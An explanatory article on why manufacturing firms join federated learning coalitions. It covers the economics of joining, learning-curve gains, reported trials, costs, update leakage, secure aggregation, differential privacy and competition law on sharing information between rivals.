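# Why manufacturers join federated learning coalitions, and what makes the coalitions grow

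## What is a federated learning coalition?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on several parties' data without any of them handing over the raw data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends a central server only the changes that training made to the model. The server merges these changes into one model and sends it to every party. A federated learning coalition is a group of organisations that train a model together in this way. *What is federated machine learning?* (Parra-Moyano, Schmedders and Werner, 2026) describes the idea as sending the algorithm to the data, instead of sending the data to the algorithm as in ordinary training.

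Google researchers coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) for training on phones, whose owners' photos and typed messages were too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists phone-based systems in production at Google, Apple and Meta. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers also took an interest, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to any set of entities that solve a machine-learning problem together under a central coordinator, keep their raw data local and exchange only updates limited to what the task needs. *Federated Learning in Practice* proposes a newer definition with more emphasis on control, under which each participant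 should be able to decide which computations may use its data.

The word "client" in this literature misleads outsiders. It means a participant in the training, never a customer. McMahan and colleagues used it for the participating phones, in the computing sense of a device that talks to a server, and the word remained in use when companies took the phones' place. "Member" is a plainer word for the same thing.

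### Ten machining firms

Suppose that ten firms mill metal parts, each on about twenty similar machines. Each machine has a spindle, the motor-driven shaft that turns the cutting tool. When the spindle's bearings fail without warning, the machine stands idle until someone replaces the spindle. Each firm wants a model that uses vibration, temperature and motor current to predict these failures a week or two ahead. To train one, a firm needs records of failed spindles with sensor readings from the weeks before each failure, but the firms have an average of only four such records each.

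The firms are fictitious, but the scarcity of failure records is realistic. *DSF Core*, a study of how to extend the life of industrial equipment, models the motor and spindle of one friction-welding machine and gives a mean time of 22.5 years to failure from mechanical fatigue. Twenty such spindles would produce a little under one fatigue failure a year in the long run, so four records would take more than four years to collect. This is only a rough guide, because milling machines differ from welding machines and some faults come much sooner (the same model has the lubricant failing after 4.4 years). Still, a firm that maintains its machines well will have few failures to learn from.

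Together the ten firms have forty records. The obvious way to combine them would be to put them in one database, but that could reveal a good deal about each firm's business. Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction* that sensor recordings may reveal production conditions, machining strategies and material properties. Dhada, Jain and colleagues faced the same problem in their work on "collaborative prognosis", in which machines learn from the failures of similar machines elsewhere. They turned to federated learning because commercial sensitivity can prevent companies from exchanging sensor data.

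### One training round

Training runs in rounds. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, divide a round into four steps:

1. Every member downloads the current shared model from the server. In the first round this is usually a model with random parameters, the parameters being the numbers that determine its predictions.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records, which shifts the parameters.
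3. Each member uploads the shifted parameters, or only the shifts.
4. The server merges the uploads into a new shared model and sends it out at the start of the next round.

The rounds go on until the model settles down or the members reach a number of rounds fixed beforehand.

The merging in step 4 is usually a weighted average. In the method that McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging, each member's parameters count in proportion to the number of records it trained on. If member k has n_k records out of n in total and ends its local training with parameters w_k, then

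```
new shared model = (n_1/n)·w_1 + (n_2/n)·w_2 + ... + (n_K/n)·w_K
```

One parameter might be the vibration level above which the model predicts a failure, set at 5.0 millimetres per second when the round begins. Firm A trains on six failure records, and its copy of the parameter rises to 5.6. Firm B has two records and ends at 4.4. The other eight firms have four records each and all end at 5.2. The server computes (6 × 5.6 + 2 × 4.4 + 32 × 5.2) / 40 = 5.22 and sends that value to everyone. Firm A's value has 15 per cent of the weight in this average, and Firm B's has 5 per cent. A real model has far more parameters, and the server averages each of them in the same way. The smaller of the two networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters.

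Averaging two models does not always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged them. The average performed much better than either original network on the full set of training images when both had started from the same parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different random parameters. Every round therefore starts with all members downloading the same model.

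Each firm keeps its failure records to itself throughout this process. Its uploads can still reveal something about the data behind them, though never more than the data contain, and usually much less. This leakage is a drawback of joining, and how much it matters depends on the manufacturer.

Khan and colleagues applied the procedure to metal cutting. They divided real wear data from milling tools among three simulated sites and trained a shared model on the sensor signals for a hundred rounds, with five passes over the local data in each round. The shared model's average error was 17.9 micrometres, compared with 19.2 to 33.3 for models trained on a single site's data.

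The ten firms hold the same kinds of measurement on different spindles, and researchers call this arrangement horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same things. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city with many customers in common. Parties in a vertical arrangement exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of finished parameters. Peer-to-peer schemes have no server, and members average their models with those of a few neighbours, but somebody still has to choose the model and find out what went wrong when training fails.

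### Phones, plants and separate companies

Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" training, across phones and similar devices, from "cross-silo" training, across organisations or data centres. A cross-device system may span up to ten billion devices, and each round uses between 50 and 5,000 of them. At least one in twenty of those is likely to drop out before the round ends, and a given phone will probably take part only once. A cross-silo system typically has between two and a hundred members, which are nearly always available and can take part in every round.

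Manufacturing coalitions are small because few companies run comparable machinery. *Application of Federated Machine Learning in Manufacturing* (2022) contrasts these few companies with the billions of Android users. One phone leaving makes no noticeable difference, but if one of the ten machining firms leaves, the coalition loses about a tenth of its failure records, so the other nine have reason to care whether it stays.

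Motive is rarely an issue when federated learning runs on phones. As Huang and colleagues observe, a word-prediction model trains automatically as part of the app, so the user has little to negotiate. Companies, by contrast, plan for the long term and have people who can work out whether a project pays. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, therefore suits companies better than it suits phone users.

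"Cross-silo" covers both separate companies that want a common model but cannot share data and a single company that cannot combine data from its own regions. If one company owned all ten machine shops, head office could order them to take part. It would own the resulting model and count every shop's gain as its own. It would still have to pay for the engineering, but it would not have to consider whether helping one shop hurts another. Ten separate companies each decide for themselves, and they may be competing for the same orders. A trial across one company's plants can therefore show how accurate a shared model gets, but it provides very little evidence about whether separate firms would have joined.

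### The coordinator, the software platform and the machine supplier

A coalition needs a coordinator to run the server and combine the members' updates. The coordinator usually also handles contracts and admits new members. In every deployment that Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) came across in their interviews for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, a single trusted party did this work, most often the member that led the group. This arrangement is delicate among rivals because, without extra protection, the coordinator sees each firm's upload separately before averaging it with the others.

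A software platform supplies the programs and sometimes the computing power. *Enabling Federated Learning Services Using OPC UA, Linked Data and GAIA-X* (Friedrich, Vogt and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for such a platform in a German project on predicting the life of cutting tools. The platform sends training tasks to a program that has access to one firm's data, and that program runs the training and returns the result. The platform also aligns data that firms record at different rates or with different fields, and offers rented computing power to small firms without the equipment or staff. Experiments to validate the design were still in progress when the paper was published.

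The same project shows that the parties can want different things from the model. Friedrich and colleagues expect toolmakers to use it for new services, such as recommending settings for a given machine and material. The firms that buy the tools want to run each one longer without risking a breakage.

A machine supplier can also provide the starting point. *Fleet learning of thermal error compensation in machine tools* (Stoop, Bleicher and colleagues) proposes that the supplier build an initial model during development and install it in every machine it sells. The model corrects for the small errors that arise when a machine's parts warm up and expand. Each machine then adapts the model to its own workshop, sends the new parameters to a central cloud and gets the merged version back. The paper tests the scheme on two machines of the same type, one beside the door of a Zurich workshop without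 climate control and the other in an air-conditioned hall in Vienna. The supplier does not compete with its customers, and a better model makes its machines easier to sell. It therefore has a motive, which a rival machining firm lacks, to coordinate a coalition or even pay for one.

### The decision to join

A firm that considers joining can write its decision as a sum:

```
net gain = V − C − L + P
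```

A firm joins the coalition if V − C − L + P is at least zero, where V is the value of the better model, C is the cost of joining, L is the profit lost to rivals that the coalition has strengthened, and P is any payment the firm receives. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule, in which a participant joins when its gain from the shared model is at least as large as its own cost, and the server can pay some participants to join. This rule omits L, which is needed when firms sell to the same customers.

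V is the extra money the firm gains by using the shared model instead of its own local model. A more accurate forecast adds to V only if the firm acts on it. Friedrich and colleagues cite estimates that machining firms use on average only 50 to 80 per cent of a milling tool's effective life, and that tool failures cause 7 to 20 per cent of milling machines' downtime. Here, V would be the money saved by preventing tool waste and downtime that the local model would not have prevented.

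C covers everything the firm gives up by participating (engineering, legal work, staff time and the exposure of secrets), except for effects on its market position.

L is the awkward term because it should count only the damage that depends on the firm's own decision. If the other nine firms will train a model without the tenth, they will grow stronger anyway, so the tenth firm's L is only the damage from the extra strength that its four records give them. If the coalition would collapse without the tenth firm, L is all the damage that better-equipped rivals can do to that firm.

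P can be negative, as when members pay a fee.

Suppose that for each of the ten firms, V is €45,000 a year, C is €30,000 and L is €20,000. Without a payment, V − C − L is −€5,000, so the firm stays out. A payment of €5,000 a year from the supplier would be just enough to bring it in. A single company that owned all ten shops would have no L to subtract and would gain €15,000 a year per shop.

### Non-rivalry, Nash equilibrium and core stability

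A good is non-rival when one person's use of it leaves it intact for others. A milling machine is rival because two firms cannot cut different parts on it at the same time. A trained model is a file, so giving a tenth firm a copy costs almost nothing and makes the other nine copies no less accurate. There is therefore no technical reason to deny a copy to any firm that wants one. However, the profit a firm can make from the model depends on who else has it. L arises because, if all ten firms predict their spindle failures equally well, none of them can win an order by being the only one that delivers on time.

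V depends on who else has joined, so a firm has to guess what the others will do to work out what it would gain by joining. A Nash equilibrium is a set of decisions in which nobody could do better by changing only their own, and there can be more than one. Suppose the ten firms sell in different regions, so that L is zero, and V is €5,000 for every other member. If all ten are in, each gains €45,000 − €30,000 = €15,000 and would get nothing if it left, so all stay. If all ten are out, a firm that joined alone would pay €30,000 to be the only member, so all stay out. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the firms could get stuck in the worse one. In Hu and colleagues' model, too, a coalition that everyone expects to be empty stays empty.

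In a Nash equilibrium, no firm would gain by changing its decision alone, but firms can also talk to one another and leave together. An arrangement is core-stable when no group of firms could leave together and each be better off. Suppose four of the ten firms cut titanium, which loads their spindles in a similar way, and a model trained only on their records would be worth €50,000 a year to each of them. With the same joining cost, each would net €20,000 in a coalition of four, against €15,000 in the coalition of ten. None of the four would leave alone, but they would leave as a group, so the coalition of ten is a Nash equilibrium but is not core-stable.

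## How much better is the shared model than a firm's own?

V, the value of the better model, depends on mistakes. The shared model has to miss fewer failures or raise fewer false alarms than the model a firm could train on its own records. More records usually reduce the number of mistakes, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A learning curve describes this pattern, and a common form of it is

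```
error = a + b/n^β
```

where n is the number of training records. The constant a is the error that would remain however many records the firm collected, for instance because some bearings fail without any change in vibration beforehand. The rest, b/n^β, is the reducible error. Its size depends on b, and the speed at which it shrinks depends on β (beta). The examples below use β = 0.5, the rate at which the error of a simple average falls as the sample grows. Neural networks often learn more slowly than that.

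If the members of a coalition have 10,000 records of one kind between them and b is 1, the shared model's reducible error is 1/√10,000, or 1 per cent.

| Records the firm brings | Reducible error alone | Reducible error in the coalition | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.00% | 1.00% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.16% | 1.00% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 1.41% | 1.00% | 29% |
| 9,000 | 1.05% | 1.00% | 5% |

A firm with a share s of the records cuts its reducible error by 1 − s^β, so the firms that bring the fewest records gain most. Total error falls by a smaller percentage than the table shows for reducible error, because a does not change. If a is 2 per cent, total error goes from 5.2 to 3.0 per cent for the firm with 1,000 records, and from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for the firm with 5,000. Slower learning makes every gain smaller, but the firms with the fewest records still gain most. With β = 0.25, the firm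 with 1,000 records cuts its reducible error by 44 per cent and the firm with 5,000 cuts it by 16 per cent.

The curve also flattens as the coalition grows. If ten firms have 1,000 records each, the second to join cuts the reducible error from 3.16 to 2.24 per cent, and the tenth cuts it from 1.05 to 1.00. Halving the reducible error takes four times as many records when β is 0.5, and sixteen times as many when β is 0.25.

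A large firm therefore improves the other firms' accuracy a lot but gains little accuracy itself. If the firm with 5,000 records stayed out, the firm with 1,000 would cut its reducible error by 55 per cent instead of 68. But the large firm may save just as much money as the small one, since a firm with five times the records probably makes about five times the parts. If the small firm inspects 1,000 parts a month and the large one 5,000, the shared model prevents about 22 mistakes a month at the small firm and about 21 at the large one.

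All these figures assume that other firms' records are as useful to a firm as its own. Records from different machines or materials are less useful, and can even make the firm's predictions worse.

### Experiments that divide one dataset

Much of the manufacturing evidence comes from experiments that split a single dataset among simulated coalition members. Khan and colleagues did this in their tool-wear experiment, training one set of models for three simulated sites on sensor data, as described earlier, and another on photographs of the cutting edge. The shared model's average error was 17.90 micrometres with sensor data and 18.73 with photographs.

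| Site | Tools | Sensor error alone | Reduction from sharing | Image error alone | Reduction from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 19.21 | 7% | 29.97 | 38% |
| B | 2 | 33.28 | 46% | 35.68 | 48% |
| C | 2 | 27.58 | 35% | 52.69 | 64% |

Site A had the most tools and gained the least, as the learning curve predicts. Sites B and C had two tools each but got quite different results, so it also matters which tools a site has. The experiment used only seven tools for training and three for testing, so one unusual tool could change these numbers a good deal.

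The average also hides the shared sensor model's poorer results on adhesion, in which material from the workpiece sticks to the cutting edge. The shared model's error on adhesion was 70.75 micrometres, while the three local models had errors between 56 and 62. Adhesion was the rarer kind of wear and the harder one to detect from sensor signals.

*Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) divides simulated engine data among ten members and predicts how many cycles each engine has left. On one of the four subsets, the worst local model had a typical error of 36.54 cycles, against 17.70 for the shared model. The gain looks large because the comparison uses the worst of ten members. The shared model also beat the average local model on all four subsets, though by a smaller margin on the subset where engines ran under six operating conditions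 and failed in two ways. A firm with few failure records cannot easily tell whether they are typical, so joining partly protects it against having a bad sample.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) reports larger gains in predicting product yield at three chemical plants. Mean squared error was 63, 78 and 50 per cent lower than with local training, and the paper links the largest reduction to a shortage of local data. Squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement, since a 78 per cent fall in mean squared error is a fall of about 53 per cent in the typical error.

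### Why accuracy misleads when failures are rare

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. When nearly every machine is healthy, a model can score well on accuracy by always predicting that a machine is healthy. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of real failures that the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

*A Federated Learning Framework for Data-Sovereign Predictive Maintenance in Distributed Smart Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, 2026) splits a public maintenance dataset among simulated factories. The shared model reached an accuracy of 97.17 per cent, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. These figures imply that about 3.4 per cent of the records are failures. In 1,000 records, the model would catch 17 of the 34 failures, miss the other 17 and raise about 11 false alarms, making about 28 mistakes in total.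 A program that always predicted "no failure" would catch none of the failures but make only 34 mistakes, for an accuracy of 96.6 per cent.

*A Federated Learning Framework for Privacy-Preserving Predictive Maintenance in Distributed Smart Manufacturing* (2026), an April preprint with nearly the same title and abstract as the published article, reports an accuracy of 99.93 per cent and a recall of 0.98 on the same dataset. The two accuracy figures differ by less than three percentage points, but the published article's recall of 0.50 means 25 times as many missed failures. The published article's lower figures are safer to use. Both abstracts compare the shared model with models trained on all the data in one place, so neither measures what a factory would gain over training alone.

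Failures can be even rarer. In production-line data that Bosch released for a public competition, 6,879 of 1,184,687 products failed quality control, so a model that passed every product would be 99.4 per cent accurate.

### Trials with real plants and separate companies

Electronics makers use automated optical inspection, in which a camera checks each circuit board after soldering and flags suspected faults. Many alarms are false, but an operator must check every flagged board. Siemens and the software company Katulu trained a shared model to improve this inspection at two Siemens plants, in Erlangen and Amberg. Their *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023) reports that recall rose from 77 to 95 per cent and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84 to 98 per cent.

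These figures compare the shared model at the start with the same model later in operation, not with one that either plant could have trained alone. The engineers also had to replace the plants' decision-tree model with a neural network, because the old model did not work with the federated system. A comparison with the old system would therefore mix the effect of sharing with the effect of changing the type of model. Both plants belong to one company. The white paper invited other electronics manufacturers to join, but Siemens' *General, yet specific* (2026) still describes the system as running at the same two plants. It also calls a single model for both a compromise, because their production lines and temperature profiles differ.

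A project in Vienna and Darmstadt involved separate organisations but has not yet measured a gain. Gehrer, Dumss and colleagues (2024), in *EuProGigant*, connected three very similar milling machines, all quarter-scale models for training and demonstration, at two universities and one company. They used the rules of Gaia-X, a European initiative for exchanging data between organisations. They left out a fourth machine because its controller and drives came from a different maker. They collected 41,501 labelled samples to predict the condition of the cutting tool, and planned to test later whether the shared model beats one trained on a single machine.

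The best evidence on separate companies comes from Rachinger, Thielen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving THT-AOI Image Classification through Federated Learning*. They trained models to recognise false alarms in images of solder joints, and tested them on data from several electronics manufacturers. The shared model removed 23.6 per cent of the false alarms, compared with about 21 per cent for local training, a relative improvement of 12.1 per cent. The comparison is fair because both let through the same share of errors, 1.0 per cent.

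A difference of 25 alarms in 1,000 is much smaller than most of the gains in the divided datasets, even though the conditions were favourable. Rachinger told SMT007 Magazine (2025) that the data came from customers of one inspection-machine maker, who all had the same machine, so it had the same structure everywhere. Data quality still differed between companies and clearly affected the results. Since the researchers tested on the manufacturers' combined data, the average does not show which manufacturers gained most or whether any lost.

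### From error to money

A firm can turn a change in error into a yearly saving by pricing each kind of mistake:

```
saving = missed failures avoided × cost of a miss
       + false alarms avoided × cost of a false alarm
```

A false alarm costs little to check, but false alarms can be very common. At its plant in Rastatt, Siemens found that only 60 per cent of boards passed inspection the first time, and that 97.5 per cent of the alarms on the rest were false. That means 390 false alarms and 10 real faults in every 1,000 boards. A plant with the same rates that inspected 100,000 boards a year would have 39,000 false alarms. Based on the percentages from Rachinger and colleagues, a local model would remove about 8,200 of these and a shared model about 9,200. If an operator's check costs €2, the shared model would save an extra €2,000 a year. The plant would have to inspect about 1.5 million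 boards a year to cover the €30,000 joining cost from the earlier example. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from different factories.

Missed failures, by contrast, are rare and expensive. Suppose a breakdown costs €10,000, a planned repair €2,000 and an unnecessary check €500. Each extra failure caught in time saves €8,000, as much as avoiding sixteen false alarms. If Ahmmed's model caught 60 per cent of failures instead of 50, it would catch 3.4 more in every 1,000 records and save about €27,000, but its accuracy would rise by only a third of a percentage point.

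A firm can trade missed failures for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how high the predicted risk of failure must be before the model raises an alarm. When two models make different numbers of each mistake, which one is cheaper depends on what those mistakes cost the firm. Many more unnecessary checks are justified for a pump whose failure stops a whole production line than for one with a spare beside it.

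Better predictions of tool wear save money by reducing scrap and the number of tools thrown away too early. A careful firm changes a tool before it starts to spoil parts, and the less it trusts its predictions, the earlier it does so. Suppose spoilage starts at 300 micrometres of wear and the firm leaves a margin of twice its model's average error. With the sensor errors that Khan and colleagues measured, site B would change tools at 233 micrometres using its own model and at 264 using the shared one. If tools wear steadily, it would need about 12 per cent fewer of them, saving nearly €12,000 on a tool budget of €100,000. Site A would save only about €1,000. A firm that has been running its tools too long would benefit from less scrap instead.

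General estimates of what predictive maintenance can save are a poor guide to V. One consultancy's figures, which Gehrer and colleagues cite, are up to 70 per cent less unplanned downtime and up to 25 per cent lower maintenance costs. These are upper limits for the technology as a whole, and a firm could get part of that saving from a local model.

### Where one firm's data run out

The n in the learning curve has to count examples of what the model is supposed to predict. Each of the ten machining firms can record millions of readings from healthy spindles and still have only four failures to learn from. A firm would need about forty years to collect on its own the 36 failures that its partners hold.

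Electronics makers have a similar problem. Because production data are so unbalanced, the ColEP project at FAU, the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, studies how electronics manufacturers and equipment makers could use their process and quality data together. Small workshops are often short of even ordinary records. Gehrer and colleagues point out that these workshops rarely have enough identical machines to build a useful dataset.

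A new product line starts with no records. The decision-tree model that Siemens used at Erlangen and Amberg worked only for the kinds of circuit board it was trained on, and engineers had to adapt it to every new kind, production line and location. A coalition can help if other members already make something similar. If they have 9,000 relevant records and the new line has 100, the shared model cuts the line's reducible error by 90 per cent (with β = 0.5). The reduction falls to 68 per cent once the line has 1,000 records of its own, and to 29 per cent once it has 9,000. Much of the benefit to a product line therefore comes early, whereas a firm that sees one spindle failure a year may need the other members' records for decades.

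### Alternatives to joining

A firm can often get more out of the data it already has. Siemens reports that software for reducing false alarms raised the share of boards passing first time at Rastatt by 42 per cent, which would take it from 60 to about 85 per cent. The investment paid for itself in eight months, and Siemens mentions no partners. AWS's *Siemens Electronics Factory Erlangen Reduces Machine Learning Deployment Time by 80%* (2024) reports that the Erlangen factory's own models halved the rate of false alarms. Both accounts come from companies selling the software, and their starting points differ from Rachinger's. But they suggest that a firm with a poor local model should first try to improve it. V is the gain over the best model the firm could reasonably build alone, which may be much better than the one it uses now.

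A firm could also buy data, though the secrecy that keeps firms from sharing data also makes them reluctant to sell it. A system designed by Gehrer and colleagues offers a way around this by letting a model owner pay to train on a manufacturer's data without receiving it. A firm could use such a market to benefit from others' records without giving its rivals a copy of the resulting model. Gehrer and colleagues leave the question of payments to later research, so it is hard to say whether this would be cheaper than joining a coalition.

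*FedTR* (Sathiamoorthy, Huai and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) combines synthetic data, which a computer generates, with pretrained models, which have already learned from another large collection of data. The researchers wanted to find defects in the labels on HP ink cartridges by locating and reading the printed text. Their models learned first from 858,750 synthetic images of text, and then from a few hundred photographs of cartridges, which the researchers divided among simulated plants.

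For locating text, the pretrained model had an F1 score of 0.248 before any training on cartridge photographs. Training it further on 100 photographs from one plant raised the score to 0.686, and training across three plants raised it to 0.718. One plant's own photographs therefore provided about 93 per cent of the improvement. For reading the text, a single plant's model was slightly more accurate than the shared model, at 0.995 against 0.991. The researchers suggest that the synthetic text already resembled the text on the labels. They tested on only about 38 photographs, so neither difference is very reliable.

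Printed text is a favourable case for synthetic data because a computer can generate as much of it as anyone wants. Spindle failures are harder to imitate, since a simulator can produce records only of the kinds of failure its builders thought to include, and a firm still needs some real failures to check the results.

A good pretrained model reduces the gain from joining, and the learning curve gives a rough estimate of how much. If pretraining is worth m extra records of the right kind, n becomes n + m both for the firm alone and for the coalition. Without pretraining, the firm that brought 1,000 of the 10,000 records cuts its reducible error by 68 per cent by joining. The reduction falls to 57 per cent when m is 1,000 and to 26 per cent when m is 10,000.

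## What does joining cost, and what may rivals lawfully share?

The joining cost, C, was €30,000 a year in the example of the ten machining firms. A firm pays part of it once, before its first training round, and the rest every year it stays. Companies rarely publish either figure. In Smart Industry's *Unlocking collective intelligence* (2025), Thor Wuest, an engineering professor at the University of South Carolina, lists cleaning, masking, standardising and securely sending the data as costs, but gives no prices. The €30,000 and the amounts in this table are made up.

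| Cost | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Common data formats | Once | €20,000 |
| Connection to plant systems | Once | €25,000 |
| Legal review and contract | Once | €15,000 |
| Labelling failures | Every year | €5,000 |
| Monitoring the model | Every year | €5,200 |
| Approving updated models | Every year | €4,800 |

Spread over four years, the one-off €60,000 comes to €15,000 a year, and the recurring costs add another €15,000.

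Firms that log vibration under different names, at different rates and in different units have to agree on one standard before they can train a model together. They also have to agree on what counts as a failure, since one firm may replace a spindle when it seizes and another when a fitter hears a noise. A coalition of firms with the same machine, like the electronics makers that Rachinger and colleagues studied, has less to agree on.

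The training program then needs access to the plant's machine data and a connection through the firewall to the coordinator's server. Sometimes the firm must also replace a working model, as Siemens did.

Lawyers have to settle who owns the shared model and who may use it. In Manufacturing USA, a network of American institutes where competitors run joint research projects, some institutes own the results and license them to companies, while others leave ownership with the companies that did the work. NextFlex, the institute for flexible electronics, gives every member a licence to evaluate a result, but members need a separate agreement with the developer to use it commercially. A machining firm would want to run the spindle model every day, so it would need the commercial rights from the start.

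The recurring costs include labelling, which means opening a failed spindle and recording what went wrong, and monitoring, which means checking the model's predictions against what later happens. An engineer should also test each updated model before the firm relies on it, because it can behave differently from the last. If two days of testing cost €1,200, testing quarterly updates costs €4,800 a year and monthly updates €14,400. Transferring data costs little for a small model. The smaller digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues takes up about 0.8 megabytes, so a hundred rounds of downloads and uploads would move about 160 megabytes per member.

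A firm cannot get its one-off spending back by leaving. The firm in the earlier example would lose €5,000 a year by joining if V were €45,000 and L were €20,000. But once it has spent the €60,000, staying costs €15,000 a year plus L, so it gains €10,000 a year by staying. A supplier that wanted the firm to join could therefore pay €20,000 towards the installation and nothing afterwards.

### Which secrets are at stake

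A process recipe is the combination of settings, such as speeds, temperatures and times, that a firm has found to work. A rival that learned it could skip the trial and error. A firm's yield is the share of its parts that come out right. If a firm spends €100 on every part it starts, each good part costs it €125 at a yield of 80 per cent and about €105 at 95 per cent, so a rival that knew the yield could estimate how low the firm can bid. Failure rates show how often machines stand idle, and a competing salesperson could use them to cast doubt on a firm's delivery dates.

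Some machine settings are not secret. Manufacturing USA lists machine settings for various conditions among the things companies can usefully share. Scott Miller, NextFlex's director of technology, advises members with a "secret sauce" to keep it out of joint projects. A machining firm could do this by leaving its most unusual jobs out of the training data. Leaving out cutting speeds altogether would do more to weaken the model's predictions of tool wear, because speed strongly affects how fast a tool wears.

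### What model updates can reveal

An update shows how a firm's data changed the model. If Firm A's updates keep raising the vibration level that signals a failure, Firm A's spindles probably vibrate more before failing than other firms' spindles do. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct training images from updates. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could infer facts about participants' data that were unrelated to the model's task.

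Training records are easiest to reconstruct exactly when an update comes from a few records and a single training step. Reconstruction is harder when a firm trains for many steps on many records, as in federated averaging. A general pattern, such as an unusual material or a high failure rate, is harder to hide than an individual record because it affects many records in the same way.

*TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), presents keeping raw data local as a way to reduce privacy risks. Wuest goes too far when he writes that sharing updates instead of data removes the concerns about leaks and corporate spying.

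In ordinary federated averaging, each member also tells the coordinator how many records it has, because the coordinator uses these numbers to weight the members' updates. In the spindle example, these numbers are the firms' failure counts.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator compute the sum of the members' updates without seeing any single one. Suppose three firms with equally many records want to upload changes of 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2 to one parameter. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one firm adds to its upload and the other subtracts:

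```
Firm A:   0.6 + 7.3 + 2.1 = 10.0
Firm B:  −0.6 − 7.3 + 4.0 = −3.9
Firm C:   0.2 − 2.1 − 4.0 = −5.9
Sum:                         0.2
```

The random numbers cancel, so the coordinator gets the correct sum but cannot work out any single firm's change. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can hide the record counts in the same way.

The method barely reduces accuracy. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017) calculates that, with 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, members would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. Members also have to exchange keys and handle dropouts, but ten companies with reliable servers can manage that.

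Secure aggregation does not protect what the sum reveals. In a coalition of two, each firm can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, whereas nine firms in a coalition of ten would have to work together to expose the tenth. The coordinator also can't inspect individual updates for errors.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, including the finished model. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out one record barely changes the probability of any result. The parameter ε (epsilon) caps that change at a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection but needs more noise.

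Adding noise to protect privacy makes published figures less accurate. Suppose the ten firms publish only their total number of spindle failures, with ε = 0.5. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 failures, which is 7 per cent of the coalition's forty failures but would be 71 per cent of one firm's four. If the firms do not trust the coordinator and each adds the full noise to its own count, the combined noise rises to about 8.9 failures, or 22 per cent. With secure aggregation, each firm can add a smaller share of the noise, and the combined noise falls back to about 2.8 failures.

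This noise hides whether any one failure happened, but not a firm's failure rate, which depends on all its records together. To hide all six of Firm A's records, the noise would have to be six times as large, about 17 failures or 42 per cent of the total. Training a model takes more noise, because every round produces another result to protect, and more computing, because the software has to limit each record's influence separately. Phone companies can spread the noise over thousands of phones per round, but a coalition of ten cannot. Secure aggregation and a careful choice of training data would probably be more useful to the machining firms than strong differential privacy.

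### When joint training becomes an information exchange

EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover exchanges of both raw data and processed information, whether direct or through a third party. A coalition therefore cannot assume it complies with the law just because its members send only model updates, or send them only to a coordinator.

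The main legal concern is sharing information that helps rivals predict what a firm will do in the market. The guidelines treat exchanges about prices, production capacity, demand and future sales as especially serious, and the Commission may be able to act against them without proving an actual effect on the market. Old data and data combined from many firms carry less risk. For data pools, the guidelines suggest that each participant should see only its own data and the combined result, and that an independent manager could run the pool under strict confidentiality rules. Federated learning with secure aggregation and an independent coordinator comes close to this arrangement.

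Joint training can restrict competition through what goes into the model or through what comes out of it. Encryption helps only with the inputs.

A tool-wear model is low-risk because its inputs are sensor signals, and knowing when a cutter will wear out does not help a firm guess its rivals' next bids. The main danger is side information. If every worn tool produces one record, a firm's monthly record count shows roughly how much it is cutting, and therefore how much spare capacity it has. The coalition should hide these counts or replace them with fixed weights.

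A demand model trained on order books is much riskier. Its updates may reveal current orders, and every member receives the same forecasts. If the model predicts a weak quarter and all the firms cut output at once, prices may stay high. A model that recommends prices is riskier still, because rivals that follow its recommendations could stop undercutting one another even if none of them saw another's data.

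An EU exemption for joint research and development could also help some coalitions. It covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent, but generally requires that all of them have full access to the final results. Training a maintenance model may not count as research and development. If it does, a coalition that gave weaker models to members who contributed less might lose the exemption.

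### The US position after the withdrawn guidelines

American firms currently have less official guidance. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* describes the "safety zones" in the 2000 guidelines, which covered collaborations that the authorities would normally leave alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), and were still working on them when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) appeared in July.

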